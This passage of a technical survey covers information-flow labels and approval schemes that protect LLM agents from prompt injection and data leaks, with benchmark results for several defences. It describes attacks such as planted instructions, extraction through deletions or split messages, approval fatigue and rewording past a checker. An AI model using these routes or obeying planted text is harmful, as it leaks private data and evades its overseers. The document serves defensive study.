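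For the repository assistant, this suggests one agent for private files and another for public ones. Task B then works, because the contract question and the public fix go to different agents and nothing passes between them. But if the owner wants to announce the September launch, the public agent needs a date from the private contract, and the date must keep its label H.

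## Approving the releases that a task needs

The launch date from the private contract keeps its label H, so permitted flow stops the repository assistant from announcing it on the public project page, even though the owner is entitled to publish it. Many ordinary tasks, such as sending an auditor the totals from private invoices, have the same problem.

The assistant cannot clear the block by reading more, because a join never loosens a label. Even if the assistant reads a public note from the owner saying "the launch date is no longer secret", H ⊔ L = H, so the check still fails. The same rule stops an attacker from clearing the block by putting such a sentence in the context.

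Kravchenko and colleagues prove that in APPA only three things can clear a refused release: an approval for the call, a trusted function that produces a version fit for release, or a cast that supplies a missing label. The contract already has its label, so a cast cannot help. The proof does not cover changes in the outside world. If the owner made the contract public, a new session would read it as L, but the old session's context label would stay at H.

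### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification loosens a confidentiality label without changing the labeled text. If the owner declassifies the launch date, its label changes from H to L, while the price in the same contract stays at H. Endorsement does the same for an integrity label. If the owner reads a stranger's bug report and confirms that the assistant may act on it, the report's label changes from U to T.

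LLMbda, a language designed by Garby and colleagues, separates the two operations, so endorsing a secret password leaves it secret. An endorsement has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached it, because otherwise an attacker could get their own text endorsed.

Declassification needs similar protection. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call a release robust if an attacker cannot affect whether the system releases information or which information it releases. Their example is a one-line program that publishes a secret value *z* if a public flag *x* is true. An attacker who can set *x* controls whether the program publishes a secret, and one who can replace *z* with another secret controls which secret it publishes.

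For the launch announcement, *x* corresponds to the request and *z* to the text. A stranger must not be able to trigger the announcement by asking for the date in a comment, or make the assistant publish the price instead. An agent can enforce both conditions by releasing private data only when the context and the text are trusted. Attackers then learn no more by interfering than by watching, so a reviewer can judge the releases in ordinary runs without considering every possible attack.

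The condition that untrusted data must not influence releases is too strict for some work. When a customer asks a support agent about an order, the question is untrusted, yet it determines what the agent releases. Myers and colleagues therefore let a system endorse untrusted data, which gives that data limited influence. The support system could endorse the order number after checking that the order belongs to that customer.

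### Who can approve a release

A fixed rule, a person, a redactor or a model can decide whether to approve a release. A deterministic redactor is ordinary code that removes or extracts predefined parts of a text.

| Approver | What it sees | What it can get wrong | What its approval usually covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Labels, recipient, tool and arguments | Cases its author did not foresee | Every matching call until someone changes the rule |
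| Person | What the prompt shows | A detail the prompt omits, or a prompt they barely read | One call, or a whole document if they relabel it |
| Deterministic redactor | The text and a list of fields or patterns | A secret in an unexpected place | The redacted copy, wherever it goes next |
| Model | The text and any context it receives | The meaning of the text, especially if an attacker wrote part of it | One call or one text, as the designer chooses |

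A redactor suits one of the test tasks from Kravchenko and colleagues, in which the user asks the agent to find an employee's onboarding buddy in a confidential HR file and email only the name. The redactor makes a copy with a looser label, as Sanitize does in Agenra, and leaves out the other personal details. This works well if the buddy's name has its own field. But if somebody has typed "Jordan, until Alice is back from medical leave" into that field, code that copies the field will also release the fact that Alice is on medical leave.

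A model can help decide whether to release data without making the final decision. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value such as a file path. Trusted code then puts the value into a standard form, checks it against trusted data and releases it for one destination field only. The paper calls this declassification, although the process mostly concerns untrusted data and is closer to endorsement as defined here. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, lets a model that classifies text veto a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve one. If that model makes a mistake, it can block useful work or fail to stop a leak, but it cannot override the other checks.

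### APPA's approval for one exact call

An approval that loosens a label affects every later check on that data. APPA can instead approve a single tool call and leave all the labels alone. Suppose a support agent has read an internal customer ticket and needs to email part of it to an outside engineer:

1. The agent requests the email. The engineer is not among the permitted readers, so the check fails.
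2. APPA fixes the exact call, including the tool, the recipient and the text.
3. It sends the call to an approver, which may be a rule, a person or a model. An administrator has set limits in advance on what this approver may allow.
4. If the approver agrees, APPA records the approval, uses it up and runs the call in a single step.
5. The context label stays the same. A second email needs a new approval, even if only one word is different.

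Because the approval covers the exact text, an attacker who plants an instruction cannot get one message approved and then send another. The limits matter most when the approver is a model. If it may approve only recipients inside the company, an attacker who fools it still cannot get a message approved for an outside address. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that each release that fails the label check needs its own approval within such limits. The proof does not cover whether the approver decides well.

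*Agent libOS* also ties an approval to the versions of the source data, so the approval lapses if a source changes before the message goes out. Neither kind of approval can control what the recipient does with the message.

When APPA refuses a call, it also lists the available remedies, such as requesting an approval or using a redactor. In the same 20 office scenarios that tested child branches, the share of completed tasks fell to 35% when APPA refused calls without listing remedies.

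### Prudentia and the ten-item to-do list

Approving every call separately can be tedious. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES, to ask people for approval less often. In their example, a harmless email labelled U contains a to-do list with ten items, and each item needs a tool that requires a trusted context. FIDES hides the email in a variable, but the planner has to read the list to know what to do.

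If the planner reads the email without endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. Prudentia can instead prompt the user to endorse the email before the planner reads it. The email's label changes to T, the context stays trusted, and all ten calls go ahead after one decision.

However, the user's one decision has to cover more. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the email, the user has to spot it among the other ten before endorsing the email, whereas approving calls one by one gives a separate chance to notice it. Prudentia allows a tool to send data out if either trusted action or permitted flow holds, so once the user endorses the email, the eleventh item could send a private file to the attacker without another prompt, even though endorsement leaves confidentiality labels unchanged.

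Sometimes Prudentia doesn't need to ask the user for approval. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The agent planned only to display the results, so it read the untrusted text without endorsement and finished without interrupting the user.

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let *v* be the number of human decisions a task needs. Then

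HITL load = sum of *v* over all completed tasks

TCR@*k* = tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k* / all tasks

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. Three succeed, with zero, one and ten approvals respectively, and the fourth fails. The HITL load is 11, TCR@0 is 25% and TCR@1 is 50%. If one endorsement replaces the ten approvals, the load falls to 2 and TCR@1 rises to 75%.

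The researchers compared Prudentia with FIDES on AgentDojo, and let a person approve the calls that either system would otherwise block:

| Model | HITL load: FIDES | HITL load: Prudentia | TCR@0: FIDES | TCR@0: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

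The paper's headline result, up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, comes from o4-mini. With GPT-5 the reduction was 5.7 times, or about one approval for every 11 completed tasks instead of one for every two. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES. The measure ignores failed tasks, so an agent that fails more often can appear to need fewer approvals, which may explain part of that gap. When approvals were unlimited, FIDES completed 56.3% of the tasks with GPT-4o and Prudentia completed 61.4%. Prudentia also cost about twice as much per task with that model. The results suggest that planning around labels requires a capable model, and current models are stronger than any of the four tested.

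Prudentia does not let the agent declassify data. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should judge the particular call. If the owner declassified the whole contract to announce the launch date, the assistant could later publish the price as well. But the "either" rule already allows private data to be released without approval from a trusted context, so under Prudentia the assistant could announce the launch date without asking anyone if nothing untrusted had entered the context.

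### How carefully people approve

The experiments on Prudentia assume that a person approves every call a successful task needs and stops every attack. Studies suggest that real people are less reliable than this.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these studies, an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers did not refuse the command even when they had seen few prompts.

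A model that reviews commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones. People caught only six that it had missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The experiment also concerned dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence about whether people would recognise a confidential detail in an outgoing message.

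Yan tested decisions closer to that problem. In a simulated day, 113 people outside the software industry supervised an assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people noticeably more careful. Those who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task, while those who saw only ten prompts, because a model handled the routine actions, approved 46%.

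A third group could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and later approved 67% of the excessive requests they saw. That figure may overstate how permissive the group was, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests their rule covered. Even so, the assistant carried out more excessive actions in the third group than in the group that had to approve each action.

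Designers should be careful about letting a system turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule, because a long run of approvals may reflect habit more than trust. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Unclear prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them the prompt had not made the command's effect clear, and in 80 the user had switched off approval.

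Tracked labels can improve the approval prompt because they record where the outgoing data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into "report.csv". When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's provenance reveals the problem.

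The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

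Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. A prompt like this takes about half a minute, so an organisation can use it only if the labels already decide most calls.

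### A separate model that checks the outgoing text

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, give the routine decisions to a model that never sees the conversation. Their system, FlowSeal, protects a personal assistant that holds sensitive records, such as a diagnosis, and talks to outsiders who may try to extract them. It works as follows:

1. The owner or an automated process registers each sensitive record, its owner and the people who may receive it. FlowSeal marks all these records as tainted.
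2. The agent requests a tool call that would write or share something, and ordinary code intercepts it.
3. The code looks up the recipient. It lets the call through for a trusted recipient and refuses it for a banned one.
4. For anyone else, the code collects every tainted record that the recipient may not see. It sends these records and the proposed text to a separate model, the checker.
5. The checker answers "SAFE" if the text contains nothing derived from the records, and "BLOCKED" otherwise. The code enforces the answer.

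Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". Code ensures that the check runs, that the checker receives the relevant records and that its answer is enforced. An outsider can't avoid the check by presenting a request for information as teamwork. But the checker must still judge whether a given sentence reveals a diagnosis. The guarantee also assumes that somebody has registered the right records and that the tools behave as declared.

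Much of the practical benefit depends on the checker's judgement. When the researchers replaced the checker with a fixed answer of "BLOCKED", the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, because the simulated owners ignored requests for permission. With a fixed answer of "SAFE", it completed 79.4% of them but leaked 24.9% of the protected items in one type of attack. With the real checker, it completed 72.4% and leaked 0.5%.

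The checker sometimes misses paraphrases and sometimes blocks harmless text that only mentions a record by name. An outsider could also try to split a secret across several messages that each look harmless. Even with isolation, an attacker may be able to influence the checker by shaping the proposed text, which it has to read. A blocked agent can also reword its message and try again, which raises the risk of a leak. If the checker missed 2% of leaking messages, independently each time, ten attempts would give about an 18% chance that at least one got through.

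In Task B, the checker would compare the public fix with the private contract, find nothing in common and let the assistant publish. This avoids label creep but carries the same risk as Sightline if the estimate is wrong. The date in the launch announcement comes from the contract, though, so "BLOCKED" is the correct answer there, and the assistant has to ask the owner for permission to share the record.

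That permission lasts longer than an APPA approval. FlowSeal treats the recipient as trusted for the records the owner named, so a later message could include the contract's price as well as the date. The published algorithm also lets calls to trusted recipients through without further checks, so anyone who implements it has to make sure that permission to share one record doesn't also allow sharing all the others.

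FlowSeal often fails to make releases that the owner would allow. In tests where the owner agreed whenever asked, it disclosed 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four defences based on prompts or a model that filters output. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for permission less often, 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01. Asking less often can't fully explain the gap, because requests fell by less than a third while disclosures fell by about half or more. A blocked agent can also get past the checker by removing the private detail. The assistant might then announce that the launch is "coming soon", which reveals nothing from the contract but leaves out the date the owner wanted to publish.

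## Testing whether the labels stop leaks

The rules determine what each scheme should allow or block, but only a test can show whether the labels are right, whether the model can still finish its work, and how often people have to step in. A test needs to measure completed work as well as leaks, because a system can avoid leaks by refusing everything, as did the version of FlowSeal whose checker always returned "BLOCKED".

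### A fair comparison

A fair test would use the same tasks, tools, model and sink rules throughout, and vary only the labels. For the repository assistant, write_public_file would always accept only public data. The test would compare three versions of read_file:

1. The tool has a fixed "high" label because some of its files are private.
2. Each file has its own label, which the system joins to the context label.
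3. Each file has its own label, and the system hides private files in variables.

If the labels are right and the model makes no mistakes, the results should be:

| Task | Fixed label | Tracked label | Tracked label with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix a public file | Block | Allow | Allow |
| B: answer a private question, then fix a public file | Block | Block | Allow |
| C: follow planted instructions to publish a private file | Block | Block | Block |
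| Announce a date from a private contract | Ask the owner | Ask the owner | Ask the owner |

The test would show how far real results fall short of this table, for example because the model confuses variable names or someone mislabels a file. It should measure leaks, harmless tasks completed and approvals requested.

The scorer should count leaks by inspecting what reached the public repository, not what the model tried to send. Searching for the secret's exact words would miss a paraphrase, so a person or a second model also has to compare the meaning of the published text with the secret. Some test cases should involve no attacker, such as a version of Task B in which the model copies a private line into the public fix.

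The harmless tasks should include releases that the policy permits, because counting only leaks does not show whether a system also blocks permitted releases. Kravchenko and colleagues tested 30 deliveries to authorised recipients and 30 to unauthorised ones. Two configurations of Microsoft's FIDES blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries but also all 30 authorised ones, because their rules did not link each record to the people allowed to receive it. APPA also blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries, but it completed 24 of the authorised ones.

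Tests should count approvals separately because a system that always asks for approval instead of blocking an action can appear both safe and useful. The results should include the share of tasks completed without any approval, as in the tests of Prudentia.

The test also needs an undefended agent, to show that the attacks work. In 160 AgentDojo office runs by Kravchenko and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never followed the planted instructions, even without a defence, so any defence would have scored zero leaks in those runs. Whoever assigns the labels should not have seen the attacks, and the fixed and tracked labels should come from the same records.

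No published study appears to compare all three versions in this way. Studies by Costa and colleagues and by Kravchenko and colleagues compared tracking with and without hiding, but did not test fixed labels. Ji and colleagues tested fixed labels without a tracked version. Cai and colleagues gave their two systems the same source and sink annotations, but measured how well the systems detected flows, not how many tasks an agent finished. The simulation by Gregory and colleagues combined both kinds of label but did not run a language model. Any comparison of fixed and tracked labels must therefore draw on studies with different tasks, models and attacks.

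### Tracking with and without hiding

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, pairing each user task with every attack in the same simulated environment. The attacks planted instructions that named the agent's own tools, and the agent ran on GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open a hidden variable and follow instructions inside it. With policy checks, none succeeded against either planner.

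AgentDojo reported three successful attacks on FIDES with policy checks, but the researchers counted none after reviewing the scores by hand. For every planner, they excluded calls that the policy had blocked, actions it allowed (such as creating a calendar event with no participants), and attacks that only changed the agent's answer, for example to recommend a particular hotel. A false recommendation can still mislead the user, but these policies aren't designed to prevent it.

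The policy checks stopped much of the harmless work too. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, basic tracking | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, basic tracking | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
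| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than basic tracking's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. Basic tracking did better than FIDES in the travel environment, where the policy rarely blocked anything. Many travel tasks use tools such as the calendar, which may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data reaches the wrong person, and these tasks didn't send private data to the wrong person. The basic planner could therefore read hotel reviews and act on them directly, while FIDES hid the reviews from its planner and had to extract each fact through a quarantined model.

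Costa and colleagues also tested a planner that could pass variables to tools but never see their contents. Without policy checks, it completed 43% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 2% with o1. Some of GPT-4o's successes were lucky guesses, in which it picked a highly rated hotel without having seen any ratings.

The labels also made the security test easier. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The zero therefore shows that the checks work when the fields an attack uses are already marked untrusted, but not that an administrator would have chosen those labels. FIDES also hid only untrusted data in these tests, so the results are better evidence about injection than about agents that handle data of mixed sensitivity.

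A 2026 comparison on newer models gives a less favourable picture of hiding. Kravchenko and colleagues set up two versions of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, one that only tracked labels and one that also hid data and used a quarantined model. They ran both, along with APPA, on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks that test poisoned memory, hijacked actions and data theft. A "chaos" prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in the data. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share of runs in which an attack succeeded:

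| Model and prompt | Tracking | Tracking with hiding | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, standard | 55.8% / 0% | 26.7% / 0% | 69.2% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, chaos | 60.8% / 25.0% | 24.2% / 5.0% | 70.0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, standard | 72.5% / 0.8% | 65.8% / 3.3% | 64.2% / 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, chaos | 74.2% / 30.0% | 74.2% / 25.0% | 69.2% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, standard | 70.8% / 0% | 40.0% / 0% | 75.8% / 0% |
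| Gemini 3.7 Flash, chaos | 64.2% / 30.8% | 53.3% / 18.3% | 76.7% / 0% |

Hiding reduced the number of attacks under the chaos prompt, but it never increased the share of completed tasks and often lowered it sharply. This is the opposite of the 2025 result. The tasks, policies and software all differed, so the cause is unclear. The researchers also compared their own system with FIDES versions they had configured themselves.

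Many of the successful attacks worked because a rule was missing. The tracking version did not check data that went from the agent's memory to the user, so even correct labels could not stop leaks along that path. Under the chaos prompt, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against this version.

The other half of the study used Bench-Corp, the same 20 office scenarios used to test child branches. APPA completed 87% to 91% of these tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded. The two FIDES versions completed 36% to 46%, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. With enforcement turned off, agents completed 87% to 94% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 45% of runs. The FIDES rules stopped about half of the useful work but few of the attacks. They could not express some requirements the scenarios tested, such as sending a release only once or logging a legal clearance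 first. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for using rules that fit the work than for using any kind of label.

The two halves total 6,600 runs, 1,320 of them with APPA's protection on. No attack succeeded in those 1,320 runs, and APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of the tasks. The lower figure is probably somewhat too low, because on three memory tasks the scorer often rejected correct answers that lacked an exact phrase.

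### Fixed attributes and harmless work

SEAgent provides the best test of fixed labels. Ji and colleagues found that attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT, which runs each tool in its own compartment, and 0% against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, where attacks succeeded against the undefended agent 7% to 80% of the time, depending on their type. Fixed labels can stop every attack in a benchmark, just as tracked labels can.

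The researchers measured harmless work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. They counted how often the agent made the right tool call with the right arguments:

| Tools needed for the task | No defence | SEAgent | Harmless tasks SEAgent flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

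These are good results, but they don't show that SEAgent would have completed as much work on AgentDojo, where it stopped the attacks. AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks often pass outside text to a consequential tool. Few API-Bank tasks seem to do this, since both false alarms there involved the Wikipedia tool.

In the FIDES tests, basic tracking completed only 20% of the Slack tasks with GPT-4o because untrusted text had entered the context. Under the same sink rules, a fixed label would block at least as much, because it has to cover the least trusted text a tool can return and so marks even the tool's trusted results as untrusted. SEAgent has different rules and lets some tools run anyway because it treats them as harmless enough, so only a test on the same tasks could show how many it would complete.

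Ji and colleagues also tested SEAgent with several agents working together on travel and mortgage tasks. They left out the labels and rules in that test because a language model simulated the tools. The results therefore measure SEAgent's overhead and memory system, not how much work its labels would block.

### How results change between studies

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processed about 2.8 times as much text. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but that model excludes attacks that only change what the agent tells the user. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels through which it could leak data.

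Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with three newer models while testing their own defence. They sorted the attacks into groups and reported the group that succeeded most often. Each cell gives that attack rate, then the share of tasks completed:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
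| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

The 36.1% attack rate is far above the zero in CaMeL's own results. The new tests may have included attacks outside CaMeL's threat model, used different policies, or connected CaMeL to the benchmark differently. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, CaMeL completed at most 3.75% of tasks with any of the three models.

FIDES did even worse in their tests on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. When the agent used Qwen, attacks succeeded in 40.5% of cases with FIDES and 19.0% without any defence, and the agent completed no tasks with FIDES. A check that can only block calls should not double the number of successful attacks, so this result probably reflects the setup more than information-flow control.

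Results conflict even when models are tested without a defense. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted every planted instruction in the office runs by Kravchenko and colleagues, but Li and colleagues found a group of attacks that always succeeded against it. The two teams used different attacks and different sets of tasks. An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which attacks the researchers tried, and a difference between two studies may have nothing to do with the labels.

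### Adding the user's request to the check

PACE combines two checks before each tool call. The first searches the data's recorded path for routes from untrusted or protected sources to an unsafe call. The second derives permissions from the user's request and compares them with what the call would do, including which resource it would change and who would receive the data.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with the same three models and compared it with other defences on each type of attack. PACE had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. On the full benchmarks, its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent.

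They also switched the checks on and off for 1,167 test cases with Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Version | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Data paths only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Permissions from the request only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

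In these two benchmarks, checking only the data paths stopped every attack but also blocked most of the useful work, an extreme form of label creep. A path shows that outside text could have influenced a call, but not whether the user asked for that call. Comparing the call with the user's request recovered much of the lost work, so this comparison may be an alternative to hiding data when untrusted text keeps blocking actions the user explicitly requested.

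The full system still halved the number of completed AgentDyn tasks in this selection, but reduced it only slightly on the full benchmark. The researchers attribute such discrepancies to a different mix of tasks. Unlike the version their proofs cover, the version they tested can restore a call that the path check has blocked.

PACE's results are mainly evidence about planted instructions. Suppose the user asks the calendar agent to email colleagues about a moved meeting, and the agent, without any planted instruction, mentions a medical appointment. The request authorises the email and its recipients. PACE also scans outgoing data for registered secrets, including encoded copies, but it can miss a paraphrase or translation, so the mention of the appointment might get through.

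### Leaks without planted instructions

The tests of FlowSeal concern confidentiality more directly. Shim and colleagues used 105 scenarios in which an outsider tries to get private information from a personal assistant, and ran each three times. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the assistant's model and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether it had leaked anything. The outsider used ordinary requests instead of hidden instructions:

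- **Shared page.** The outsider asks the assistant to fill in its section of a joint document.
- **Clean-up.** The outsider lists true and false statements about someone's health and asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones. The remaining statements are the true ones.
- **Two channels.** An email asks the assistant to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

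The researchers compared FlowSeal with five defences that rely on prompts or on a model that filters the output. The table gives the share of private items leaked:

| Attack | Five other defences | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 31.8% to 89.9% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | 54.2% to 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 13.3% to 63.9% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of a separate set of harmless tasks, while the others completed 25.1% to 75.9%. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack leaked none of the private items past FlowSeal and 34.7% past PrivacyChecker, a defence that uses a model to judge each flow.

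The clean-up attack shows why a deletion can be a sink. The assistant writes nothing private, but its choice of what to delete reveals which statements are true. Searching the outgoing call for private text would miss this leak. The call comes from a private context and changes a page the outsider can read, so a context label could stop it, but only if the developer has listed the deletion tool as a sink.

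These results show that a mandatory check in code can prevent leaks that the model's own judgement allows. They don't show which labels work best, because Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES or a scheme with fixed labels. Small differences may also be noise, since the version that blocked every message to an unknown recipient had a higher leak rate on the shared-page attack (1.3%) than the version that let some messages through (0.5%).

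The harmless tasks did not ask for private data, so the 72.4% does not reflect the many releases that FlowSeal misses when the owner is willing to share.

### Zero leaks in 1,320 runs

A test with no leaks can't show that the leak rate is zero. Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

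(1 − *p*)¹³²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1320) ≈ 0.23%.

If no attack succeeds in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. APPA's result would therefore be compatible with a success rate as high as one in about 440 runs. At that rate, an agent that faced 1,000 such attacks a day could fail about twice a day.

The uncertainty is larger than this because the runs were not independent. The 1,320 runs reused 44 task designs, each with three models, two prompts and five repetitions. At the extreme, if each design either always fails or never does, the test has only 44 independent results and the upper bound rises to 6.6%. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that the repetitions are not independent tasks. New scenarios provide more information than further repetitions, and bringing the bound below 1% requires about 300 independent scenarios without a leak.

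Even this bound holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, and real attackers look for cases that the test missed. When code enforces the rules, one gap can be enough, because the same attack may work every time. For example, if an administrator forgets that a network command can send data out, thousands of successful tests with email won't show whether data can leak through that command.

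### Attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues describe tests of twelve defences that work inside the model or try to detect malicious text. Attack success rates for most of them were originally reported as near zero. When other researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

Repeated attempts can also succeed where one fails. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

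Defences that enforce rules outside the model, which Narisetty and colleagues call out-of-band defences, may be harder to break because an attacker must persuade the model and also find an action that the rules allow. But researchers have mostly tested these defences with fixed sets of attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues tried to attack Progent, which limits tool calls with rules that a language model writes and updates. Progent doesn't label data or record its provenance, so this was not a test of tracked labels.

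The experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a selection of AgentDojo tasks and was repeated three times. The adaptive attack described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved, so that the model updating the rules would permit it.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
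| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but it reduced the number of completed tasks and required about 15 times as many model calls. However, the adaptive attack was less effective than the standard one, perhaps because its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. The researchers conclude that the result is consistent with rules outside the model being harder to defeat, but doesn't establish that they are.

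Li and colleagues tested PACE against a more persistent attacker, a search program that could try up to 50 runs on each of 30 AgentDojo targets. The program succeeded on 21 targets without a defence and on none with PACE. With only 30 targets, the 95% interval for the attack success rate with PACE extends to 11.4%, and the test covered a single model.

An adaptive test of tracked labels should attack the labels as well as the model. The protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose includes faking the source of data, manipulating the person who approves a call, and looking for side channels. For the repository assistant, testers could

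- plant instructions in a file that the system labels as trusted,
- try to make a private repository public before reading it,
- hide an extra item in a document that the owner is likely to endorse, or
- use a harmless-looking action, such as rebuilding a website, to signal a private answer.

Testers should know the sink rules and be able to revise each attack after a refusal. They should also record how many approval requests each attack causes, because an attacker who can't get past the code may try to wear down the person who reviews those requests.

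### Signs of a badly set scheme

Once a scheme is in use, an organisation can check the logs for problems that a benchmark missed. Warning signs include no blocked actions, constant approval requests and sessions that end fully restricted.

If the system never blocks anything, the agent may never have tried anything forbidden. It may also be that all the data counts as public, a sink is missing from the rules, or the system records violations without enforcing them. Testers can check by adding a dummy private file and asking the agent to publish it in the public repository. If the file appears there, the scheme isn't working. They should repeat the test for each sink, including web requests and deletions, and with a paraphrase of the file.

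**Constant approval requests** usually mean that the labels are too strict or that no rule allows a routine release. The log should show which tool and label caused each request. If people approve nearly all of them, the requests may be needless, or people may have stopped reading them. An occasional dummy request that should clearly be refused can show whether people are still reading.

**Sessions that end fully restricted** are a sign of label creep. With readers labels, a session is fully restricted when the user is the only permitted reader left, or when there are no permitted readers. The system should record the final context label of each session and the call that first made it stricter. Some restricted sessions are normal, because the repository assistant will sometimes need a private file. If nearly every session ends with a private context, the wrapper may be labelling every file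 as private. If one tool causes most of the restrictions, the developer can label its results individually or hide them from the planner.
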